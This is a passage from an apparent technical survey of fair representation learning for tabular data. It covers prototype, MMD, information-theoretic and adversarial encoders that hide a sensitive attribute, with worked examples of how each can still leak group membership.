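Some producers may prefer to release artificial records. In *TabFairGAN* (2021), Rajabi and Garibay train a neural network to generate tables that resemble the original data but have a weaker link between S and the label. In tests by Sohn and colleagues, TabFairGAN's results varied much more between runs than the other methods' results did, and it usually lost more accuracy than task-tailored editing. A model trained on artificial records is also used to make decisions about real people, whose features still reveal S.

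The table below assumes that the bank sees only the edited data, without S, and that the producer has estimated the groups' distributions accurately.

| Method | Changes new applicants' features | Limits the parity gap of every classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling, reweighing, resampling | No | No |
| Synthetic training data | No | No |
| Full repair, one column at a time | Yes | Only for classifiers that use a single column |
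| Partial repair | Yes | No |
| Full repair by chaining or optimal transport | Yes | Yes, to zero |
| Random repair of whole records | Yes | Yes, to (1 − λ) times the original maximum |
| Optimized pre-processing | Yes | No |
| Task-tailored pre-processing | Yes | No |

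## Learning a representation by matching the groups' distributions

Repairing whole records gets harder with every extra column, and it usually requires knowing each new applicant's group. If the data user doesn't need the output to keep the original columns, such as income, the data producer can instead train an encoder to turn each record into a short code, so that the codes have nearly the same distribution in both groups. These methods differ mainly in how they measure whether the two distributions match, and most of their weaknesses come from that measurement.

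### Prototypes

LFR, the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, describes people by their similarity to K typical records, called prototypes. A prototype v_k is a point in the same space as the data, so in lending it has an income, a level of debt and so on. The encoder first computes the distance from a record x to each prototype:

d(x, v_k) = Σ over features i of α_i · (x_i − v_ki)²

The weight α_i sets how much feature i counts. The encoder then turns the distances into probabilities:

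M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ over j of exp(−d(x, v_j))

An applicant at distances 1 and 2 from two prototypes gets the assignment (0.73, 0.27). Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms, L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y:

- Parity: L_z = Σ over k of |average M_k in group 1 − average M_k in group 0|
- Reconstruction: L_x = Σ over people of ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ = Σ over k of M_k(x) · v_k
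- Prediction: L_y = −Σ over people of [y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)], where ŷ = Σ over k of M_k(x) · w_k

The number w_k, between 0 and 1, is the predicted chance of a positive label at prototype k. If the two prototypes have incomes of $30,000 and $50,000 and repayment chances of 0.3 and 0.9, the applicant's reconstructed income is about $35,400 and the predicted chance of repayment is 0.46. The parity term alone would allow the encoder to give everyone the same assignment, but the other two terms prevent this.

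Zemel and colleagues fit the prototypes, the α_i and the w_k together with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer for smooth functions. They fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried several values for A_y and A_z. In one version, they gave each group its own feature weights because different qualities may predict success in different communities, such as economics grades in one and sports in another. On Adult, the weight for "never married" differed most between men and women.

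On the Adult, German credit and Heritage Health datasets, LFR had lower discrimination than a penalized logistic regression and a naive Bayes classifier trained on relabeled data, and it stayed fairly accurate. Its predictions for people with similar features were also the most alike. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a 2026 review, explains that shared prototypes can serve both individual and group fairness because people near the same prototype get similar predictions, and a balanced mix of groups at each prototype limits the gap between groups.

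Zemel and colleagues also tested whether a second user could reuse the codes. They removed age from the Adult features, trained LFR to hide sex and predict income, and then fitted a linear model that predicted age from the assignments. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model trained on the original features, and its discrimination was more than 97% lower. This was early evidence that the codes could be reused, although the test covered only one extra task and one type of model.

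*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares LFR with FairTFM, a pretrained model that produces fair codes for new tables without fitting an encoder to each task. FairTFM is designed to make Z independent of S among people with the same label, which corresponds to equalized odds. Its balance of fairness and accuracy was competitive with LFR's when the classifier was logistic regression, a random forest or boosted trees. *KINDER* (2026) combines prototypes with a kernel-based measure of independence.

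### What equal averages leave open

On Adult, the average probability of any prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. Total variation is half the sum of these differences, so with ten prototypes, for example, no classifier could produce a gap between men and women above 1.35 percentage points. But this limit applies only if the bank receives a single prototype for each applicant, picked at random with the probabilities M_k. In the age test, Zemel and colleagues passed on the whole list of probabilities, and the parity term equalizes only the averages of those probabilities.

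Suppose there are two prototypes and the assignments are as follows.

| | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Everyone in group 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Half of group 1 | (1, 0) |
| The other half of group 1 | (0, 1) |

Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so L_z is zero. But if a bank approves anyone whose probability for either prototype is above 0.9, it approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues point out this weakness in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015).

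If two groups have the same average assignment, they also have the same average score whenever the score is linear, as ŷ is. Their approval rates can still differ once the bank turns scores into decisions. If the bank scores people by their first probability and approves those above 0.7, it approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, although both groups have an average score of 0.5.

Zemel and colleagues used a linear predictor to test whether LFR's codes revealed S, but a linear predictor cannot detect a pattern like the one in the table. Louizos and colleagues trained a random forest on LFR's codes for Adult and recovered information about S, even though LFR had the best accuracy and the lowest discrimination in their comparison.

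A producer can close this gap by releasing only the randomly picked prototype. In the example, each group then has a 50% chance of either prototype. However, people in group 0 get their code by a coin flip, and a single prototype conveys much less about a person than a list of probabilities does.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Louizos and colleagues replaced the prototypes with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers and the decoder reconstructs the record from it. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number and draws Z at random from the resulting normal distributions. In its simplest form, the variational fair autoencoder maximizes:

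E[log p(x | z, s)] − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a person's distribution of codes, q, is from p, a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone. The decoder receives S separately, so storing S in Z does not improve reconstruction and increases the KL divergence.

If S and Y are related, an encoder trained without labels may discard what predicts Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a part that predicts Y, but this can bring information about S back into the code. To remove it, they penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. It relies on a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical codes and close to 0 for distant ones:

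k(z, z′) = exp(−γ · ‖z − z′‖²)

squared MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 · average k between the groups

If both groups have the same distribution of codes, people are as similar across groups as within them, and the squared MMD is zero. With this kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only in that case. In the example above, with the first probability as the code and γ = 1, the squared MMD is 1 + 0.684 − 2 · 0.779 = 0.126, so the penalty detects the difference that LFR's parity term misses.

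However, a small MMD does not guarantee a small gap. With γ = 0.01, the squared MMD in the same example is only about 0.00002, yet a classifier can still separate the groups perfectly. Louizos and colleagues also estimated the penalty from batches of only 100 people, using 500 random features to approximate the kernel, and such a small batch will usually miss a rare code that reveals someone's group.

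On Adult, their autoencoder removed S more thoroughly than LFR did and kept most of what predicted the label. Adding the MMD penalty reduced discrimination considerably. On Heritage Health, where only 15% of patients had a hospital stay, every classifier seemed to predict "no stay" for everyone, so accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the codes were.

In a test on photographs of 38 faces, with the direction of the light as S, the learned representation lowered a linear classifier's accuracy in guessing the direction from 96% to 56.5% and raised accuracy in recognizing the person from 78% to 84.6%. Hiding S helped because lighting has nothing to do with who is in the picture. A lender can't expect the same benefit if repayment rates differ between ethnic groups.

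The encoder takes S as an input, so a credit bureau would need to know every new applicant's group, which creates the same legal risk as full repair.

Later methods apply MMD to other data or replace it with another distance. *FnRGNN* (2025) uses MMD to align the groups' codes in a network that makes numerical predictions about the nodes of a graph. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) trains an autoencoder with a penalty based on earthmover-type distances along 50 random directions, and adds noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in the data. As with partial repair, such a distance can be tiny even when the groups have no codes in common.

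*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) proves an exact link between a measure of this type and demographic parity. When the measure is applied to the predictions Ŷ, it equals a constant times a weighted sum of the differences between each group's prediction rates and the overall rates. The link depends on treating any two different predictions as equally far apart. Distances between continuous codes vary, so the result does not apply to every classifier trained on Z.

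### Limits on information

Limiting the mutual information I(Z; S) would limit the gap for every classifier, but nobody can calculate it exactly for codes produced by a neural network, so the producer needs an estimate that is never too low. *FairEnc* (2026), which describes a fair model for detecting glaucoma, explains that popular neural estimators approximate mutual information from below. Minimizing such an estimate may only make it less accurate, without removing the information. FairEnc instead uses an estimator called CLUB, which is designed to approximate mutual information from above but can also be too low if its model of the conditional distribution is poor.

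Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive an upper bound from the identity I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S):

I(Z; S) ≤ E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z))] − E[log p(x | z, s)] − H(X | S)

The KL term measures how much codes vary from person to person, and the middle term measures how badly a decoder reconstructs X from Z and S. Minimizing both pushes the encoder to keep only what S does not provide. Moyer and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. When S is the digit, Z retains features such as slant and thickness, and the decoder can draw other digits in the same handwriting. The encoder uses only X, so S is needed only during training.

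The overall distribution of codes q(z) is hard to compute, so Moyer and colleagues approximate the KL term by comparing the codes of pairs of people in a batch. The average over all pairs in the population is never lower than the true KL term, but a batch gives only an estimate of that average. A weak decoder makes the bound too high, which leads the encoder to remove more information than it needs to. The bound also includes H(X | S), the uncertainty about a record once the group is known. Training can ignore this term because it doesn't depend on the encoder, but its value is unknown. A producer can therefore lower the bound without knowing what limit on the gap it has reached.

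On the Adult dataset, income predictions from Moyer and colleagues' codes and from the variational fair autoencoder's codes were both 84.2% accurate. A separately trained network guessed sex correctly for 77.6% of people from Moyer and colleagues' codes and 88.2% from the autoencoder's. Always guessing the larger group is right 67.5% of the time, so even Moyer and colleagues' codes still contained a good deal of information about sex.

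Moyer and colleagues control the trade-off with a penalty weight that has no known relation to the final gap. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, let the user set the limit ε directly:

maximize I(X; Z | S) subject to I(Z; S) < ε

This objective uses no labels. Training raises the penalty weight whenever the estimated information exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. One run with this adjustment kept more information than the best of 25 runs with fixed weights. Song and colleagues also show that LFR, the variational fair autoencoder and several adversarial methods approximately solve the same problem, but with fixed penalty weights. Their method can handle more than two groups, and they tested it on 18 combinations of age and sex in the Heritage Health dataset.

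Song and colleagues use two estimates of I(Z; S). One is the average KL divergence between each person's codes and a fixed distribution. It is always an upper bound, but limiting it also limits everything else Z contains about X, so a strict limit makes the codes useless. In one Adult experiment, the limit was 10 nats. A binary attribute such as sex contains at most 0.69 nats, so this limit did not guarantee that the codes hid any information about sex.

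The other estimate comes from an adversary that guesses S, and it is an upper bound only if the adversary is optimal. The limit on this estimate in the same experiment was 0.1 nats. Even if the estimate were exact, the formula for groups of unequal size would allow a gap of about 48 points.

### Contrastive estimation

Gupta and colleagues want to avoid decoders, because a code that preserves enough detail to reconstruct a whole record also tends to preserve information about S. Their objective is:

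maximize I(Y; Z | S) − β · [I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)]

The part in square brackets equals I(Z; S). The first term conditions on S because, if repayment rates differ between groups, group membership itself helps to predict repayment. Rewarding I(Y; Z) would therefore favor encoders that keep information about S, which the penalty is meant to remove. I(Y; Z | S) rewards only information that predicts repayment within a group. However, it also rewards keeping a feature that predicts repayment in one group and default in the other, which a bank that doesn't know S can't use.

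To estimate I(Z; X | S), Gupta and colleagues train a scoring function f to match a record with its own code among M codes from the same group:

I(Z; X | S) ≥ E[log(exp f(z, x, s) / ((1/M) · Σ over j of exp f(z_j, x, s)))]

Since all the candidates belong to the same group, knowing S doesn't help identify the right one. The estimate can't exceed ln M, where M is the number of candidates, so the limit is 4.85 nats with 128 candidates. If the codes contain more information than that, the estimate is too low and I(Z; S) appears larger than it is. The encoder then removes too much information, which errs on the side of fairness.

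But in most of their experiments, Gupta and colleagues doubled the weight of I(Z; X | S), because this gave better results. The penalty is then no longer an upper limit on I(Z; S), as two hypothetical encoders show (in nats):

| | I(Z; X) | I(Z; X given S) | I(Z; S) | Penalty with doubled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Encoder B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −2.6 |

The penalty is lower for encoder B, even though encoder A's output contains no information about S. The theorem relating I(Z; S) to the parity gap still holds, but training no longer controls I(Z; S).

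The method still did well in tests. Gupta and colleagues trained encoders at many settings, trained a small neural network five times on each set of codes, and recorded its average accuracy and largest parity gap. They summarized each method's trade-off curve in a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Method | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.319 |
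| Song and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.191 |

Producing such a curve normally requires training each encoder from scratch. Gupta and colleagues changed β in small steps and continued training from the previous encoder, which gave them 30 points on the Adult curve with 780 passes through the data instead of 6,000.

*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) also rewards I(Y; Z | S), but combines it with a limit on the total information in Z. This removes the need for an adversary but may discard useful information along with S. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* derives bounds on how useful Z can be for a task when both I(Z; S) and I(Z; X) are limited, and finds that letting Z leak a little information about S can make Z more useful. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With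 A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* applies the stricter limit at every value of Z, and shows that the problem has a simple approximate solution in some cases if the permitted leak is small.

### Choosing which attributes to remove

With all of these methods, the producer has to choose S before training. But one customer may need codes that hide sex, while another needs codes that hide age and ethnicity. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, divide the code into a general part z and one number b_j for each sensitive attribute s_j. To hide an attribute, the user deletes its number or replaces it with noise. To hide a combination of attributes, the user deletes several. The encoder needs no sensitive attributes after training, which maximizes:

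E[log p(x | z, b) + α · log p(s | b)] − γ · KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) · Π over j of q(b_j)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

The terms reward reconstruction, make each b_j predict its own attribute, make the parts of the code independent of one another, and keep the codes close to a fixed distribution. There was already some reason to expect independent parts to help, because *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) had reported that codes that separate the sources of variation in the data more cleanly tend to lead to fairer predictions.

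To estimate the independence term, Creager and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real codes from codes whose parts they have shuffled between people. If the classifier fails to detect a pattern, information about a sensitive attribute can stay in z after the user deletes b_j. This approach did not scale well to a large set of face photographs, and they switched to a biased estimate.

The objective's goals conflict when attributes are correlated. Suppose 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of the other speak a particular language at home. If the number for language predicts language perfectly, a classifier can still use it to select the two ethnic groups at rates 60 points apart, even after the number for ethnicity is deleted. To make the two numbers independent, the encoder has to make at least one of them a worse predictor of its attribute.

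The results became less clear as the data became more realistic. On artificial images of shapes, Creager and colleagues' method removed almost all of the parity gap with very little loss of accuracy, while the alternatives reduced the gap by no more than about 5 points. On data about 1,994 US neighborhoods, it was generally more accurate than the alternatives, but not for every combination of attributes. On the face photographs, no method was best throughout, and for one combination (neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses) Creager and colleagues' method found no solution with a small gap.

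### Random codes must stay random

Creager and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the encoder's means rather than on random draws were more accurate but had far larger parity gaps. Louizos and colleagues also made their predictions from random draws because the noise helped to hide S.

Suppose the encoder's mean is −0.1 for everyone in group 0 and 0.1 for everyone in group 1, and it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that receives one draw per applicant can produce a gap of at most 8 points. If the bureau sends the means instead, perhaps because a customer complains that identical applicants get different codes, a classifier can produce a gap of 100 points.

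Repeated draws weaken the protection too. A bank that can request 100 independent draws for the same applicant and average them can produce a gap of 68 points. To keep the original limit, the bureau has to store one draw for each applicant and return it every time.

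## Learning a representation against an adversary

MMD and the other distances in the previous section are formulas that the data producer chooses before training. Adversarial methods instead use a second model, the adversary, which learns to guess S from Z while the encoder learns to make those guesses fail. If even the best possible adversary does little better than chance, no classifier that uses only Z can have a large parity gap. In practice, it is unknown how close the trained adversary is to the best possible one, and this causes most of the method's problems.

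### The training game

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, were the first to learn fair representations this way. They took the idea from domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. If an encoder makes book reviews and film reviews indistinguishable, a classifier trained on encoded book reviews is more likely to also work on film reviews. Edwards and Storkey replaced the two kinds of data with two groups of people.

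The game has four neural networks:

| Network | Receives | Produces | Learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder f | X, and in some versions S | Z | Help the classifier and decoder, and defeat the adversary |
| Classifier g | Z | A prediction of Y | Predict accurately |
| Decoder k | Z, and in some versions S | A reconstruction of X | Reconstruct accurately |
| Adversary h | Z, and in some versions Y | A guess of S | Guess accurately |

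For each small batch of people, training first adjusts the encoder, classifier and decoder slightly to reduce a combined loss, while the adversary stays fixed. It then adjusts the adversary slightly to predict group membership more accurately, while the other three stay fixed. After training, the producer keeps only the encoder.

Some versions combine the steps with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. As *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) explains, this layer passes Z on unchanged but multiplies the adversary's training signal by a negative number on its way back to the encoder, so the encoder is updated in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

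Edwards and Storkey compared their method with LFR on the Adult dataset and hospital records of diabetes patients, trying 100 settings of each method on five splits of the data. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3. On Adult, their method scored higher at every t. But they measured the gap of the classifier trained together with the encoder, so the results do not show how large a gap a new classifier could produce.

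### LAFTR's objective

Madras and colleagues adapted the game for a producer who doesn't know what users will do with Z. Their method, LAFTR, solves:

minimize over f, g and k, and maximize over h: α · L_C + β · L_Dec + γ · L_Adv

L_C is the classifier's error, L_Dec is the decoder's error, and L_Adv is the adversary's score, which is higher when it guesses better. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of prediction, reconstruction and fairness. As in the variational fair autoencoder, the decoder also receives S. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) adds an adversary to such an autoencoder.

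For demographic parity, the adversary's score is:

L_Adv = 1 − (average of |h(Z) − S| in group 0) − (average of |h(Z) − S| in group 1)

If h makes hard guesses, each average is the error rate in that group, so the score equals 1 − 2 · (balanced error). The best possible adversary's score is the largest parity gap any classifier could produce from Z, as the earlier proof showed. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the score is 2 minus the sum of the averages for the four combinations of group and label.

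Edwards and Storkey had used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which averages over everyone and so gives a small group little weight. Madras and colleagues show the problem with an example in which Z is a single bit and group 1 is 5% of the population:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

An adversary trained with cross-entropy estimates a 3% chance of group 1 when Z = 0 and a 40% chance when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so its best guess is always group 0, which suggests that Z reveals nothing. But a bank that approves only people with Z = 1 accepts 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0. The group-normalized score detects this 37-point gap.

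Cross-entropy still detects part of the leak. The adversary's estimated probabilities differ, and its loss falls by I(Z; S), here about 0.03 nats. With groups of equal size, the same 37-point gap would lower the loss by 0.11 nats, so training pushes the encoder much less to remove the leak when one group is small. The drawback of the group-normalized score is that the adversary learns slowly from its most confident mistakes, because a small change in its parameters barely changes the score in those cases.

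On Adult, the version of the score designed for a given fairness measure (demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity) tended to give the best trade-off between accuracy and that measure, especially when little unfairness remained. The demographic parity version also did better than cross-entropy there. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) compares LAFTR with the conditional method of Zhao and colleagues, which uses two adversaries instead of one and keeps the cross-entropy loss.

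### The transfer experiment

Madras and colleagues also ran the first detailed test of whether an encoder trained for one task makes classifiers for other tasks fairer. They used Heritage Health insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with S indicating whether a patient was over 70. The original task was to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero. They trained the encoder with the equalized odds adversary, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten common groups of medical conditions.

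For this test they set the reconstruction weight β to 1 because the adversary would otherwise have led the encoder to discard whatever the original task did not need. They set the classification weight α to 0 because that worked better in practice.

They compared LAFTR with the original features and with the internal representations of three other networks trained on the Charlson task. In the table, unfairness is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, averaged over the ten tasks. The last column shows how often a separately trained network guessed the age group correctly.

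| Input to the new classifiers | Average unfairness | Tasks on which fairest | Age group guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.26 | 0 | Not reported |
| Ordinary network | 0.24 | 1 | 78.7% |
| Network with a penalty for unfair outputs | 0.23 | 1 | 78.4% |
| Network with an adversary that sees only outputs and labels | 0.25 | 1 | 78.7% |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 7 | 76.1% |

Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR reduced unfairness by about 20% on average compared with the original features, but their figures for the individual tasks imply about 40%. LAFTR was only slightly less accurate than the other transferred representations. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time, so LAFTR removed roughly half of the guesser's advantage over that baseline.

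The penalty for unfair outputs did not transfer because it constrains only the network's final predictions. Suppose a network's last hidden layer contains one number for how ill a patient is and another for the patient's age. The network can avoid the penalty by giving age a weight of zero in its final step, but age remains in the hidden layer, and a new classifier for arthritis claims can give it a large weight. An adversary that receives only outputs and labels has the same limitation. Madras and colleagues show that training against the best possible adversary of this kind is equivalent to adding the classifier's unfairness to the training objective.

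This experiment also shows that a small MMD can be misleading. One network with an output-only adversary had an MMD of 0.000034 between the age groups, close to LAFTR's 0.000027. Yet the separate network predicted age as well from that network's representation as from the ordinary network's.

LAFTR's observed improvement on the new tasks was not guaranteed, because an equalized odds guarantee covers only one set of labels, here the Charlson Index. On one group of metabolic conditions, unfairness was still 0.44.

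### Why training is unstable

The encoder and the adversary can circle around a solution without reaching it, because each one's updates change the loss the other is trying to reduce. This differs from ordinary training, where every step reduces the same loss.

Suppose Z is a single number and the groups' averages are θ apart. The adversary gives each person the score φ · Z, so the difference between the groups' average scores is θ · φ. The adversary changes φ to increase this product, and the encoder then changes θ to reduce it. If each step is half the gradient, the first six rounds are:

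| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between groups, θ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Adversary's slope, φ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The encoder overshoots the fair solution, θ = 0, and reverses the groups' positions. After round 6 the groups are as far apart as at the start, but the adversary's score is −0.12, so Z appears to hide group membership. A producer who stopped training then would release data that still separate the groups.

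Edwards and Storkey also note that the encoder gets a very weak training signal if the adversary is too good, and a signal that points in a useless direction if the adversary is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped.

Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, points out that the encoder often makes its largest changes when the adversary is least informed. His remedy, dampening, scales the adversary's influence by:

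(adversary's accuracy − share of the larger group) / (1 − share of the larger group)

If the larger group is 60% of a batch and the adversary is 70% accurate, the factor is 0.25. Knobbout combines this dampening with stacking, in which the producer freezes a trained encoder and trains another on its output, so that information lost in one round cannot return in the next. He reports that the combination was better than the basic method at both hiding S and reconstructing X. However, dampening relies on ordinary accuracy. In the single-bit example above, the best accuracy equals the share of the larger group, so the factor is zero and the encoder would ignore a 37-point gap.

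The fairness weight is also hard to set. Knobbout objects that its value guarantees nothing about how well Z hides S and is hard to justify to anyone outside the project. He would rather cap the accuracy of a strong adversary, for example at 60% when it guesses gender from a loan application. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) warns that weights far above 1 can let the adversary's signal dominate and destroy the information the representation should keep. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) adjusts the weight during training and uses networks that learn the shape of the function on each connection. These changes may make the balance easier to find, but they do not show that the adversary is close to the best possible.

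### When a weak adversary makes data look fair

Any suboptimal adversary underestimates the largest parity gap, so a low score can mean either that Z contains little information about S or that the adversary fails to use the information Z contains.

*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows on the Adult dataset that an adversary can fail even when the representation still reveals sex. Feng and colleagues trained the methods of Edwards and Storkey and of Madras and colleagues with three-layer networks, and by the end neither adversary could predict sex. But when they froze the representation and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, it usually separated men and women well. The adversary had failed because of how it was trained, not because it was too small. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival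 method and published no detailed figures for this comparison. Stronger models can recover still more information, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes removal by adversarial training as often incomplete.

A producer can at least check that the adversary is able to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for models that predict whether students will answer their next question correctly. It compares the adversary's final loss with the loss from knowing only the groups' sizes. At the full fairness weight, the two differed by less than 0.005 nats. At a tenth of that weight, one model's adversary reached a loss of 0.666, against 0.692 for chance, so the code was working. Another model's adversary learned nothing even at the lower weight, so it is unclear whether that model's representation contained any information about group membership.

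Some methods reward the encoder for making the adversary uncertain instead of wrong. An adversary that is always wrong about a binary attribute reveals it perfectly once someone reverses its guesses. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 85% accuracy on Adult for the intended task and 62% for the adversary, compared with 65% to 68% for earlier methods. If the hidden attribute was sex, as is usual on Adult, always guessing "male" would be right about 67% of the time, so an accuracy of 62% would suggest a poor adversary rather than a better-hidden attribute.

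### Wasserstein adversaries

Feng and colleagues replace the guesser with a critic, a function D that gives each code a score. Training looks for the critic with the largest difference between the groups' average scores, subject to a limit on how steeply the score can change:

W = max over D of (average D in group 0 − average D in group 1), where |D(z) − D(z′)| ≤ ‖z − z′‖

This maximum is the earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It gives the encoder a useful signal even when the critic is very good. If the groups' codes are far apart, moving them one unit closer reduces the Wasserstein distance by one, whereas the loss of an adversary that already guesses perfectly would barely change. Feng and colleagues can therefore train the critic until it stops improving before each change to the encoder. They clip the critic's parameters to a fixed range to limit its slope.

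If a classifier's score changes by at most K per unit of distance between codes, the groups' average scores differ by at most K · W. With K = 2 and W = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.02. This bound does not apply to a bank that approves everyone above a cut-off, because its decision changes abruptly at that point. As with partial repair, the groups' approval rates can then differ by 100 percentage points even when W is tiny. Feng and colleagues state that no classifier could guess S better than chance from their representation, which would be true only if W were exactly zero.

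Their own critic was also linear, so it could detect only differences between the groups' average codes. On Adult with five racial groups, the groups' average predicted scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 with the original features and from 0.237 to 0.240 with their codes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. Equalizing the average predicted scores was an easy test because they came from logistic regression, which relies on much the same averages as the critic.

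*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) clips the parameters of both the predictor and the adversary, so the bound applies to that predictor. A credit bureau cannot impose such a limit on a bank's model. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* uses a critic to reduce the need for data on S. It first trains a separate model to predict S and freezes it. It then pairs internal codes from the text classifier with codes from the frozen model, and the critic is trained to distinguish real pairs from pairs shuffled between people. On a set of short biographies, the frozen model predicted gender with 99% accuracy after training on only 1% of the training data. The bound on unfairness loosens in proportion to the frozen model's error rate.

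### Replacing the adversary

Other recent methods avoid the adversarial game by returning to fixed formulas. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures whether people with similar codes also tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent. FairSplit divides the code into a part for prediction and a part that absorbs information about S, and passes only the first part to the classifier. A dimension goes into the first part if it varies less among people with the same label than among people in the same group.

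Shkabrii and colleagues prove that:

difference between groups' average scores ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC

Here K is the number of classes, d is the number of dimensions kept, B is the largest weight in the classifier, and c depends on the groups' sizes. If the smallest group is 5% of the population, c can be as high as 28. The bound covers only linear classifiers and average scores, so, like LFR's parity term, it allows large gaps in actual decisions. It also uses a linear version of HSIC, while training uses a different kernel.

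Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, match each group's codes to a standard normal distribution. They compare characteristic functions, the averages of e^(i⟨t, Z⟩), at randomly chosen points t. Two distributions have the same averages at every t only if they are identical. Because the target is fixed, training avoids the cycling that an adversary can cause. The encoder also doesn't need S for new applicants. On Adult, a classifier predicted income with 85% accuracy, while a deep network guessed sex with 57% accuracy, where chance was 50%. That network's guesses, used as decisions, could still produce a parity gap of about 13 points.

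The number of points t needed for a reliable comparison grows quickly with the length of the code. Sinigaglia and colleagues therefore offer a less demanding version that matches only means and variances, but its guarantee covers only logistic regression. Both versions train the encoder for one known task. They defend this choice by arguing that retraining for another task can take little computation, but a bureau would then need each new customer's labels before it could supply any data.

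## Recovering the hidden attribute, and certificates against it

Researchers have often recovered the sensitive attribute from supposedly fair representations by training a model different from the adversary that the data producer used. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers that found demographic traits in text representations from which adversarial training had seemed to remove them. In *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev cited that study and five others with similar findings, and repeated the attack on three adversarial methods using the Adult dataset.

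| Method | Accuracy on income | Sex guessed by the adversary used in training | Sex guessed by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |

LAFTR's own adversary had one layer of eight units, while the new one had three layers of 200 units each. For the other two methods, a simple preprocessing step on the codes was enough.

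A stronger adversary during training may not solve the problem, because the training game may never reach a good solution. Balunović and colleagues built an example in which a perfect encoder exists. Group 0 has clusters of points around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 has clusters around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). A point's label is positive if its coordinates have the same sign. If the encoder reverses both signs for everyone in group 1, the groups coincide and the first coordinate predicts the label almost perfectly. In 100 runs from different random starting points, adversarial training was unstable and rarely hid the groups completely.

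### An automated search across eight methods

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, applying eight methods to six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and the ACS income task for Alaska and for Hawaii. They picked those two states because complex models predicted race there much better than linear ones did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

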